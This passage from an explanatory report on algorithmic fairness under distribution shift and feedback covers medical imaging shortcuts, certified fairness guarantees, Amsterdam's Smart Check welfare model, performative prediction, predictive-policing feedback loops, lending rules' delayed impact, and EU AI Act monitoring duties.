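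The disparity didn't shrink with a newer, larger dataset either. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on about 50,000 people surveyed in 1994 with one trained on about 1.6 million people surveyed in 2018. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer data. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the $50,000 income threshold was worth much more in 1994. But we wouldn't expect a larger sample to remove a gap that comes from real differences in income.

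### Demographic shortcuts in medical images

A medical imaging model may be using a person's group. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or recognise that an X-ray showed no disease. They then froze each model's internal features and tested how well those features alone could predict a patient's age, race or sex. For every task, the features contained a lot of this information, although nobody had trained the models to find it.

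A model can contain demographic information without using it to diagnose disease. However, models with more of it tended to have larger gaps between groups in the rate of errors that leave a sick patient untreated. For recognising healthy X-rays, the correlation between the amount of age information and the size of the age gap was 0.82. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of demographic shortcuts, meaning that a model uses signs of a patient's group in place of signs of disease. Some gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. These gaps cover only one of the two error rates that equalized odds requires to be equal across groups.

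Several training methods could close these gaps on held-out Boston X-rays with little loss of overall performance, but they had other drawbacks. Among the models for recognising healthy X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as expected given that the two measures conflict.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but fairness did not reliably carry over. Across 16 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from strongly positive to clearly negative. It was negative in five combinations and weak in another three. Where it was negative, choosing the fairest model in Boston tended to mean choosing a less fair one for other hospitals.

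A separate example shows how a new gap arises. A model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly declared sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error became 0.8 points more common for men and 3.9 points more common for women, which opened a gap of about 3 points. In general,

$$\text{new gap}=\text{old gap}+\text{change for women}-\text{change for men}$$

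Eliminating the gap between two groups in the training population doesn't guarantee a small gap in a new population. The shift between populations must also affect both groups about equally, and nobody can measure that from the training data.

Yang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose a model when only the training hospital's data are available. Among models that performed well overall, choosing the one with the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in training. This average covers 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, but the result won't hold in every hospital.

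Removing demographic information can also do harm. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point to research suggesting that a model may need this information when a disease is much more common in one group than in another. They also warn about levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-served group gets worse results, as it would if every diagnosis were replaced with a coin toss. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, features that carry no information about the group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also carry none about the outcome. This is the same conflict as the one between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to features instead of decisions. Partial removal is still possible, but the trade-off gets worse the more the base rates differ.

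### Guarantees that cover a range of shifts

Researchers have recently tried to guarantee fairness across a set of possible populations, so that the organisation doesn't have to predict which one it will meet. The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on which differences from the training population the set covers.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, cover changes in the sizes of the groups. Suppose a rule flags 30% of A and 40% of B. In a population divided equally between them it flags 35% of everyone, and in one that is four-fifths B it flags 38%. If ρ is B's share of the population,

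$$\text{share flagged overall}=0.30+0.10\,\rho$$

The slope, 0.10, is the gap in demographic parity. A rule flags the same share of every possible mix only if this gap is zero. Taturyan and colleagues also keep the overall share close to a target chosen in advance. Their method reweights the training data to imitate many mixes, trains a model on each version, and then looks for a weighted average of the models that stays near the target across the whole range of mixes. The method also works for equal true positive rates.

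They trained such a model on Californian census data and tested it on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Its overall rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the target than the other methods' rates did. The rate still varied somewhat between states because the guarantee assumes that each group's features and outcomes have the same distribution everywhere, which is not true of real states. The method also solves an easier version of the problem, which can reduce accuracy. On one of the two standard datasets, it lost more accuracy than the other methods in reaching a small gap in demographic parity.

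Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, allow the features within each group to change. They measure the distance between two populations by how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other (the Wasserstein distance). An auditor chooses a distance, and the method calculates the largest fairness gap that any population within that distance could have.

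This certificate doesn't cover a change in base rates because, to make the calculation possible, Ehyaei and colleagues hold fixed the share of people with each combination of group and outcome. Group B's rise in base rate from 20% to 40% would be outside the certified set no matter how large a distance the auditor chose. The method of Taturyan and colleagues lets group sizes change but not the distributions within groups, so neither guarantee covers the cases the other was designed for.

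Small groups are also harder to certify. In the version where no person's features can move further than a distance δ, the rule passes with a permitted gap of ε if

$$\frac{\text{share of people within }\delta\text{ of the threshold}}{\text{share of people in the smaller group}}+\text{measured gap}\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose that 1% of people are close enough to the threshold for such a move to change their result. The first term then adds 2 percentage points to the measured gap if the two groups are the same size. It adds 10 points if the smaller group is a tenth of the population, because the calculation allows for everyone near the threshold belonging to that group. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it may still be fair in practice. The measured gap is also uncertain. When Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people and recalculated the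 same model's fairness, the results varied widely, especially for home equity loans.

Outside the certified range, an organisation has to repair the guarantee, which can require new labels and reduce the number of requests the system answers. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports figures for systems that abstain when they are not confident enough. The guarantee there concerns precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, rather than fairness, but the same kinds of shift affect it. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75%. Correcting for the new base rate restored it to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. When the right answers changed for requests that looked the same as before, unlabelled data did not help. With a mild shift of this kind, new labels restored precision to 91%, again by roughly halving the number of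 requests answered. With a shift twice as severe, the recalibrated system abstained from every request.

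## Amsterdam's welfare screening model from training to use

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed and tried out Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its investigators should look into. The city tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found, and then ran the corrected model on live applications, where it was biased in the opposite direction.

The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had access to the model and its code. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran tests the journalists had written and returned only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in these figures may not be meaningful.

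### What the model learned from

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

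Amsterdam intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first look at an application. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Like the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, Smart Check calculated a score by adding up contributions from its features, which staff could inspect. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

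Employees reviewed flagged applications, so a flag did not lead to automatic rejection. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, describes three steps: one employee checked whether the application was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations of people on welfare. Each case was labeled by whether it had been worth investigating, a criterion the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas staff flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The records also covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate, a problem known as selective labels.

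### Choosing a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants on the second, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

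The city chose to equalise the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials were mainly concerned about the harm of investigating someone without cause and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the second measure because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The choice also had a practical advantage, because the false positive share requires outcomes only for people the model flagged. Selective labels can't give a reliable estimate of the fourth measure, the false positive rate, without further assumptions, as Weerts (2026) points out in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

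But an equal burden on two groups can leave innocent people in them with unequal risks. If π is a group's base rate and f its false positive rate, then

$$\text{false positive share}=(1-\pi)f$$

The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance. The chance is higher for innocent non-Dutch applicants because they make up a smaller share of their group.

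The implied base rates also help explain the disparity. According to Weerts, error rates can differ between groups because a model predicts less well for one group or because one group has more positive labels. The Amsterdam model caught about 44% of the Dutch cases worth investigating and 59% of the non-Dutch ones. In each group, that was only 15 to 19 percentage points more than the share of innocent people it flagged. The model was therefore weak for both groups, and the main difference was that it gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores.

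Those higher scores could reflect real errors in applications or harsher judgments by past investigators. Weerts criticises standard corrections for treating these two situations alike. If the labels are wrong, equalising the error rates does not identify who was mislabelled, so the model may still select the wrong people.

### Reweighting by group and label

In the pre-pilot, which tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city decided to correct only the disparities by nationality and migration background, and it did so by reweighting the training data.

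This differs from the importance weighting used for covariate shift, because the weights depend on a person's group and label instead of on how common their features are among new applicants. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, analyse the standard formula:

$$w=\frac{P(A)\,P(Y)}{P(A,Y)}$$

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. Suppose there are 3,000 training cases, half of them worth investigating.

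| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 900 cases, weight 1.11 | 1,100 cases, weight 0.91 |
| Non-Western | 600 cases, weight 0.83 | 400 cases, weight 1.25 |

Weighting changes the base rate from 45% in the Western group and 60% in the non-Western group to 50% in both. The algorithm then trains on the weighted cases, with their labels unchanged. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as these. The method uses nationality only during training, so the deployed model does not need it as an input, unlike a rule with a separate threshold for each group.

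For a logistic regression that includes the group as a feature, Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighting moves every score in a group by a fixed amount, measured in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}-\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid A)}{P(Y=0\mid A)}$$

In the invented example, a non-Western applicant's score falls from 60% to 50%, below Amsterdam's threshold, and a Western applicant's score rises from 52% to 57%, above it. The smaller group's scores move further because the overall base rate is closer to the larger group's. Smart Check had no nationality feature, so its correction had to work through the other features, which makes the effects on individual people harder to predict.

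On the pre-pilot data, the correction made the false positive shares almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and this disparity grew too.

### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

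The known conflict between fairness measures means that a model cannot satisfy all of them exactly, except in special cases. But a model that is unequal on every measure can still improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another when base rates differ.

The first version of Smart Check was such a model. Suppose better features had allowed it to catch 50% of Dutch cases instead of 44%, while it wrongly flagged 27% of innocent Dutch applicants instead of 26%. With nothing changed for non-Dutch applicants, all four gaps would have narrowed:

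| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | With better prediction for Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.2 points |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 3.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 16.9 points |

Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together despite different base rates, and the false positive shares are then equal as well.

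Reweighting can narrow the gaps between groups in both the share of people flagged and the share of true cases missed. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several combinations of group size and base rate. In one combination, a minority making up 20% of the population had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting cut the first gap from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the second from 10.3 to 2.1.

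As the gap narrowed, the share of true cases the model missed in the minority rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, and this rise accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it did not reveal this harm. Ionescu and colleagues are mainly concerned with medicine, where a missed case may mean a patient goes without care. In welfare screening, reweighting harms innocent members of the group with the lower recorded base rate, who become more likely to face an investigation.

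### The pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on live applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Internal tests before the pilot had suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the register, the model was better than staff at finding applications worth investigating and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

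The pilot supported neither claim. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that should be flagged. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the threshold suited the training data but not the applicants. If the base rate fell from 50% to 7% and nothing else changed, then after correcting for label shift, a score of 56% would mean a real chance of only about 9%. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 94% to preserve its original meaning. The true base rate was probably well above 7%, though, because that figure is only the share of applicants staff flagged. At such a low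 rate, nearly nine in ten of the model's flags would also have been wrong, far worse than the caseworkers' record. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and could easily have been raised.

But a lower base rate doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Suppose the corrected model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group in the pre-pilot, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates then fell to 7% and these rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 32% of non-Dutch applicants. The gap would reopen in its original direction instead of reversing.

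A change in the applicants could explain why Dutch applicants came out worse in the pilot. The size of the reweighting correction depends on the training data and stays fixed afterwards, so the correction would have been too large if non-Dutch applicants in 2023 had fewer of the features that once raised their scores. This is plausible because the pilot took place more than a year after the last pre-pilot application, but Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause and the totals can't establish one.

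Subjective labels may also have contributed. The city found that its caseworkers, like the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Staff decided which flags were wrong for both the model and the caseworkers. If they cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily after a closer look, those groups would have more recorded false positives under any screening method. The staff who checked flags in the pre-pilot also knew that their findings would not affect applicants, whereas findings in the pilot did.

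### Whether the gaps could be chance

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model during the pilot. A 22% difference between women and men could be within sampling error, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 points | ±4.1 points |

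The gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the gap in the second is only just too large for that. The conclusion changes at the point where the model wrongly flags about a fifth of all applicants. The first model wrongly flagged 14% to 18% of the Dutch and non-Dutch groups, and false positives were a bigger problem in the pilot, so the true rate could be above or below a fifth.

The same uncertainty applies to the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the margin would be wider if one group was much smaller than the other. Lighthouse Reports also obtained results for eight ways of dividing applicants, several of them by age. If the eight comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, at least one gap would exceed its 95% margin about a third of the time. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

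The reversal is therefore weaker evidence of a new bias than it first appears. But the pilot was too small to show that the model was unbiased, since even a measured gap of zero would have had a margin of error of several points. Some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public sector wanted guidance on how to test small groups.

### Officials and welfare recipients

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination but didn't see that as a reason to give up. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to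 correct.

In autumn 2021, the city first presented its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input". But in March 2022, well before the pilot, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

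Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of people on benefits. A fairer model would not have addressed these problems. A right to challenge the model's decisions would probably have done little to win recipients over either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports research on attitudes to AI in welfare, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and people who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI.

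Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned in particular that the reweighting could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off even if it equalised errors between migrants and others. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary offer of help instead of an unnecessary investigation.

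Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had supported Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applications. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Rotterdam used a welfare fraud model with far fewer precautions. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people on benefits partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. An article republished by the Pulitzer Center reports that Rotterdam took over the model's development from the consulting firm Accenture in 2018 and suspended its use in 2021 after a critical outside review. Journalists who later reconstructed the model found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

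## When a rule's decisions change the data it meets next

If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check and later retrained it, most of the new training cases would have come from applicants the model had flagged. A system's decisions often change the next set of records, and when they do, training and deployment are no longer separate phases.

A lender's decisions can affect the data used to train the next version of its lending rule. Applicants who learn that missed bills count against them may set up automatic payments. People who can't get a loan may have to turn down a job that requires a car. The lender also learns the outcomes only of the loans it made, a problem called selective labels.

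### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the population that results from using a model with parameters θ. The error that matters is then the average loss on the population the model itself produces, which they call the performative risk:

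$$PR(\theta)=E_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\left[\text{loss}(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

Suppose the lender stops refusing people and sets each borrower's interest rate according to their score. Until now it has charged everyone the rate that it will now charge for a score of 10%. Each extra 10 points of score raises the interest rate enough to add 4 points to the chance of default. For people who have missed a bill, this gives

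$$\text{default rate}=30\%+0.4\times(\text{score}-10\%)$$

For everyone else, the figure is 5% instead of 30%. The lender retrains the model after each batch of loans, and each group's new score is the group's default rate in that batch.

| Version of the model | Score, missed a bill | Default rate that follows | Score, no missed bill | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 38% | 5% | 3% |
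| Second | 38% | 41.2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Third | 41.2% | 42.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Eventually | 43.3% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The first model's estimate of a 30% default rate was correct for the old loans, but charging higher interest to cover that risk raises the rate to 38%. People who had missed a bill were originally six times as likely to default as everyone else. By the end they are 26 times as likely, although only the interest rates have changed.

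Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the population it produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the population can move for a given change in the model. γ is how sharply the loss function curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. For a single estimate with squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. The lender's ε is 0.4, and each retraining leaves 40% of the remaining distance to the stable point. If each extra point of score added more than one point to the default rate, the scores of people with a missed bill would climb until all of them defaulted.

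A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. If the lender had kept using the first model, 38% of the people with a missed bill would default instead of 43.3%. The average squared error for this group would also be slightly lower, at 0.242 compared with 0.246, even though the first model's score of 30% is too low and the stable model is better calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible performative risk. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that, for suitable loss functions, the stable and best models are close together when ε is small.

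The framework assumes that using the same model always produces the same population. Borrowers may take years to react, and a recession can change the population in the meantime.

### Patrols and crime records

In the interest rate example, the lender observes the outcome of every loan. But police mostly discover crime where they patrol, so their decisions also determine which crimes they record. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

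In the paper's simplest model, one officer covers two districts. Each day the officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to the number of incidents on record there. If the officer discovers a crime, that district's count goes up by one, while the other district's count stays the same because no officer was there.

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either district, but district A starts with 60 incidents on record and district B with 40. The officer will go to A about 60% of the time and make about 60% of new discoveries there, which seems to confirm the original records. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. Here that share averages 60% and falls between about 50% and 70% in 19 cases out of 20. If each district started with one incident, every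 possible split would be equally likely. However long the officer patrols, he or she cannot learn from the records that the districts have equal crime.

A small real difference leads to a more extreme result. Suppose the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If n is the number of incidents on record in each district, the chance that the next recorded incident is in A is

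$$\frac{0.10\,n_A}{0.10\,n_A+0.11\,n_B}$$

With equal counts, this is about 48%, so B's count tends to become higher. B then gets more patrols, which widens the gap, and in the long run it gets all of them.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the process with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Of the two districts, the one with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it eventually received all of them. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the police are, so including them reduces the error. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula gives that district about 60% of patrols, which is still slightly too high.

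The proposed correction is to discard discovered incidents more often in more heavily patrolled districts. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, discovering 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police would discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, leaving nine in each. They could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, much as importance weighting does. Either way, they only have to change the data going into the software. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the corrected predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

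The correction needs at least some patrols in every district. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences in one district and ignore them in another, the correction leaves that bias in place.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also found that feedback concentrated patrols, this time in simulations of Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, an older approach that targets places with a lot of recorded crime, but in most scenarios its bias grew faster. A city that tested both methods only briefly could miss this faster growth in bias.

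### Lending rules and later credit scores

Lending also changes what borrowers can do later, because a default damages their credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules improve the later credit scores of the group they are meant to help. They assumed that borrowers gain 75 points if they repay and lose 150 if they default, on a scale from 300 to 850. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

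$$75p-150(1-p)=225p-150$$

A loan raises a borrower's credit score on average when p, the probability of repayment, is above 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan makes money on average only when p is above 80%. Loans to people between these two figures therefore tend to raise their scores but lose the bank money. A fairness rule that leads the bank to make these loans raises the group's average score, but a rule that leads it to lend to people whose p is well below 67% can lower that average.

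In the earlier example, the lender had to accept 400 extra people from group B to equalise refusals, and 280 of them would repay. The lender would lose money on these loans, but the 400 borrowers' credit scores would rise by an average of 7.5 points. If only 240 repaid, the borrowers' scores would fall by an average of 15 points.

Liu and colleagues simulated three lending rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. One rule maximised profit, one lent to equal shares of each group (demographic parity), and one lent to equal shares of those in each group who would repay. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people. The bank had to lend to both groups at the same rate, and the larger white group had more influence on that rate. When a default cost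 ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and demographic parity no longer lowered Black people's average score. The other two rules didn't lower it in either case.

Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can raise or lower a group's average score, depending on how scores are distributed, so lending to equal shares of those in each group who would repay is not always safe. They also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, as it would if debt collectors had pursued that group harder.

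The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that refusal has no average effect on the people refused. If refusal damages their prospects, the case for lending more is stronger.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead aim directly to raise the group's scores as much as possible, within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training method that lets users cap the chance that it returns a rule with unfair long-term effects.

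### When acting on a prediction makes it wrong

Feedback can also weaken a learned pattern. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts congestion, so drivers take other roads and the congestion never appears. Perdomo and colleagues point out that police patrols may deter crime. Deterrence would counteract the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe, since police would find less crime in the district with more patrols.

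Retraining can undo a benefit of this kind. Suppose the lender offers debt advice to anyone who scores 20% or more, and the advice cuts the default rate among people with a missed bill from 30% to 10%. The retrained model scores them at 10%, so the lender stops offering them the advice and their default rate returns to 30%. The next model scores them at 30% again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The lender has made the same mistake as a hospital that sends asthma patients home because intensive care kept their death rate low.

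The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because a tiny change in a score near 20% changes the default rate by 20 points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that sudden jumps like this can quickly destabilise retraining. Any rule with a threshold carries some of this risk, but the risk is smaller if the model has many features and people's scores are spread out, because a slight change in the model then moves only a few people across the threshold.

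Recent field experiments show that predictions and recommendations can change behaviour, but they don't measure how much a decision rule changes its own future training data. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers redistributed their effort, but not in the way intended. An agency therefore can't predict even the direction of the feedback from how it wants staff to use the scores.

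Evidence on the political effects of social media feeds is mixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, whereas earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. Users choose what to click on in a feed, so neither result is a good guide to the size of feedback in lending or welfare.

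### Checking a rule after release

Organisations often don't collect the data they would need to measure feedback. Wisconsin's education department scored pupils' risk of dropping out from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. If a pupil with a high risk score graduated, the school might have helped, which would be a reason to continue the help, or the score might have been wrong, which would be a reason to fix the model.

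An organisation can tell these apart if it records each action and leaves some actions to chance. For example, the original lender refuses the 2,000 applicants out of 10,000 who have missed a bill. It could lend to 100 of them, picked at random. If 30 default, the lender loses 50, less than 1% of the 6,000 it earns on the people it accepts. Defaulting also harms those 30 people. The lender learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the three shifts described earlier, in which this rate was 30%, 49% or 10%. When it retrains, it can count each of the 100 loans 20 times so that they represent everyone it would have refused.

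A welfare agency can estimate how many errors its model misses by investigating a random sample of the applications the model didn't flag. Ensign and colleagues point out that a police officer who visited districts at random would likewise learn the true crime rates. Suppose the agency investigates 300 of 9,300 unflagged applications and finds errors in 15. It can estimate that the model missed about 465 errors, with a range of roughly 235 to 695. But if only 30 of the 300 applicants belong to a minority, the agency will probably find just one or two errors among them, too few to compare the groups. It will also have investigated 285 people whose applications had no errors.

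Even with random samples, a lender has to wait to see which loans default. In the meantime, it can watch for missed first payments, which show up within months, but these are a different label from default and may not predict it equally well in every group. When comparing defaults across years, the lender should look at loans of the same age, since newer loans have had less time to default.

Whether to retrain depends on why outcomes changed. If a recession has raised the default rate, newer loans give better estimates. If the lender's own interest rates have raised it, retraining moves the scores towards the stable point of 43%. The lender could find out which by charging a small random group the old flat rate. If people with a missed bill in that group still default at a rate of 30%, the rise among the others comes from the pricing, and the lender should reconsider its prices before it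 retrains.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in credit scoring, hiring and welfare. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both a provider and a deployer.

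Article 10 of the Act requires providers to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where the system will be used. A lending model trained in one country and sold in another would presumably need data on borrowers in the second. Providers must also examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

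Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a frozen model that a provider retrains once a year, although biased outputs could influence its training data in the same way.

Article 72, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, and deployers may supply some of the data. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions and ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither article requires an organisation to review unflagged cases at random,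 so it could collect a lot of data and still know the outcomes only of people its system selected.

Monitoring fairness usually requires knowing which groups people belong to. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this permission to deployers, with the same safeguards.

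The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the data governance duties have not changed.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
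| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting as applying to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. If that reading is right, providers of these systems have to monitor compliance two years before the main requirements take effect.

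## Language models making decisions they were not trained on

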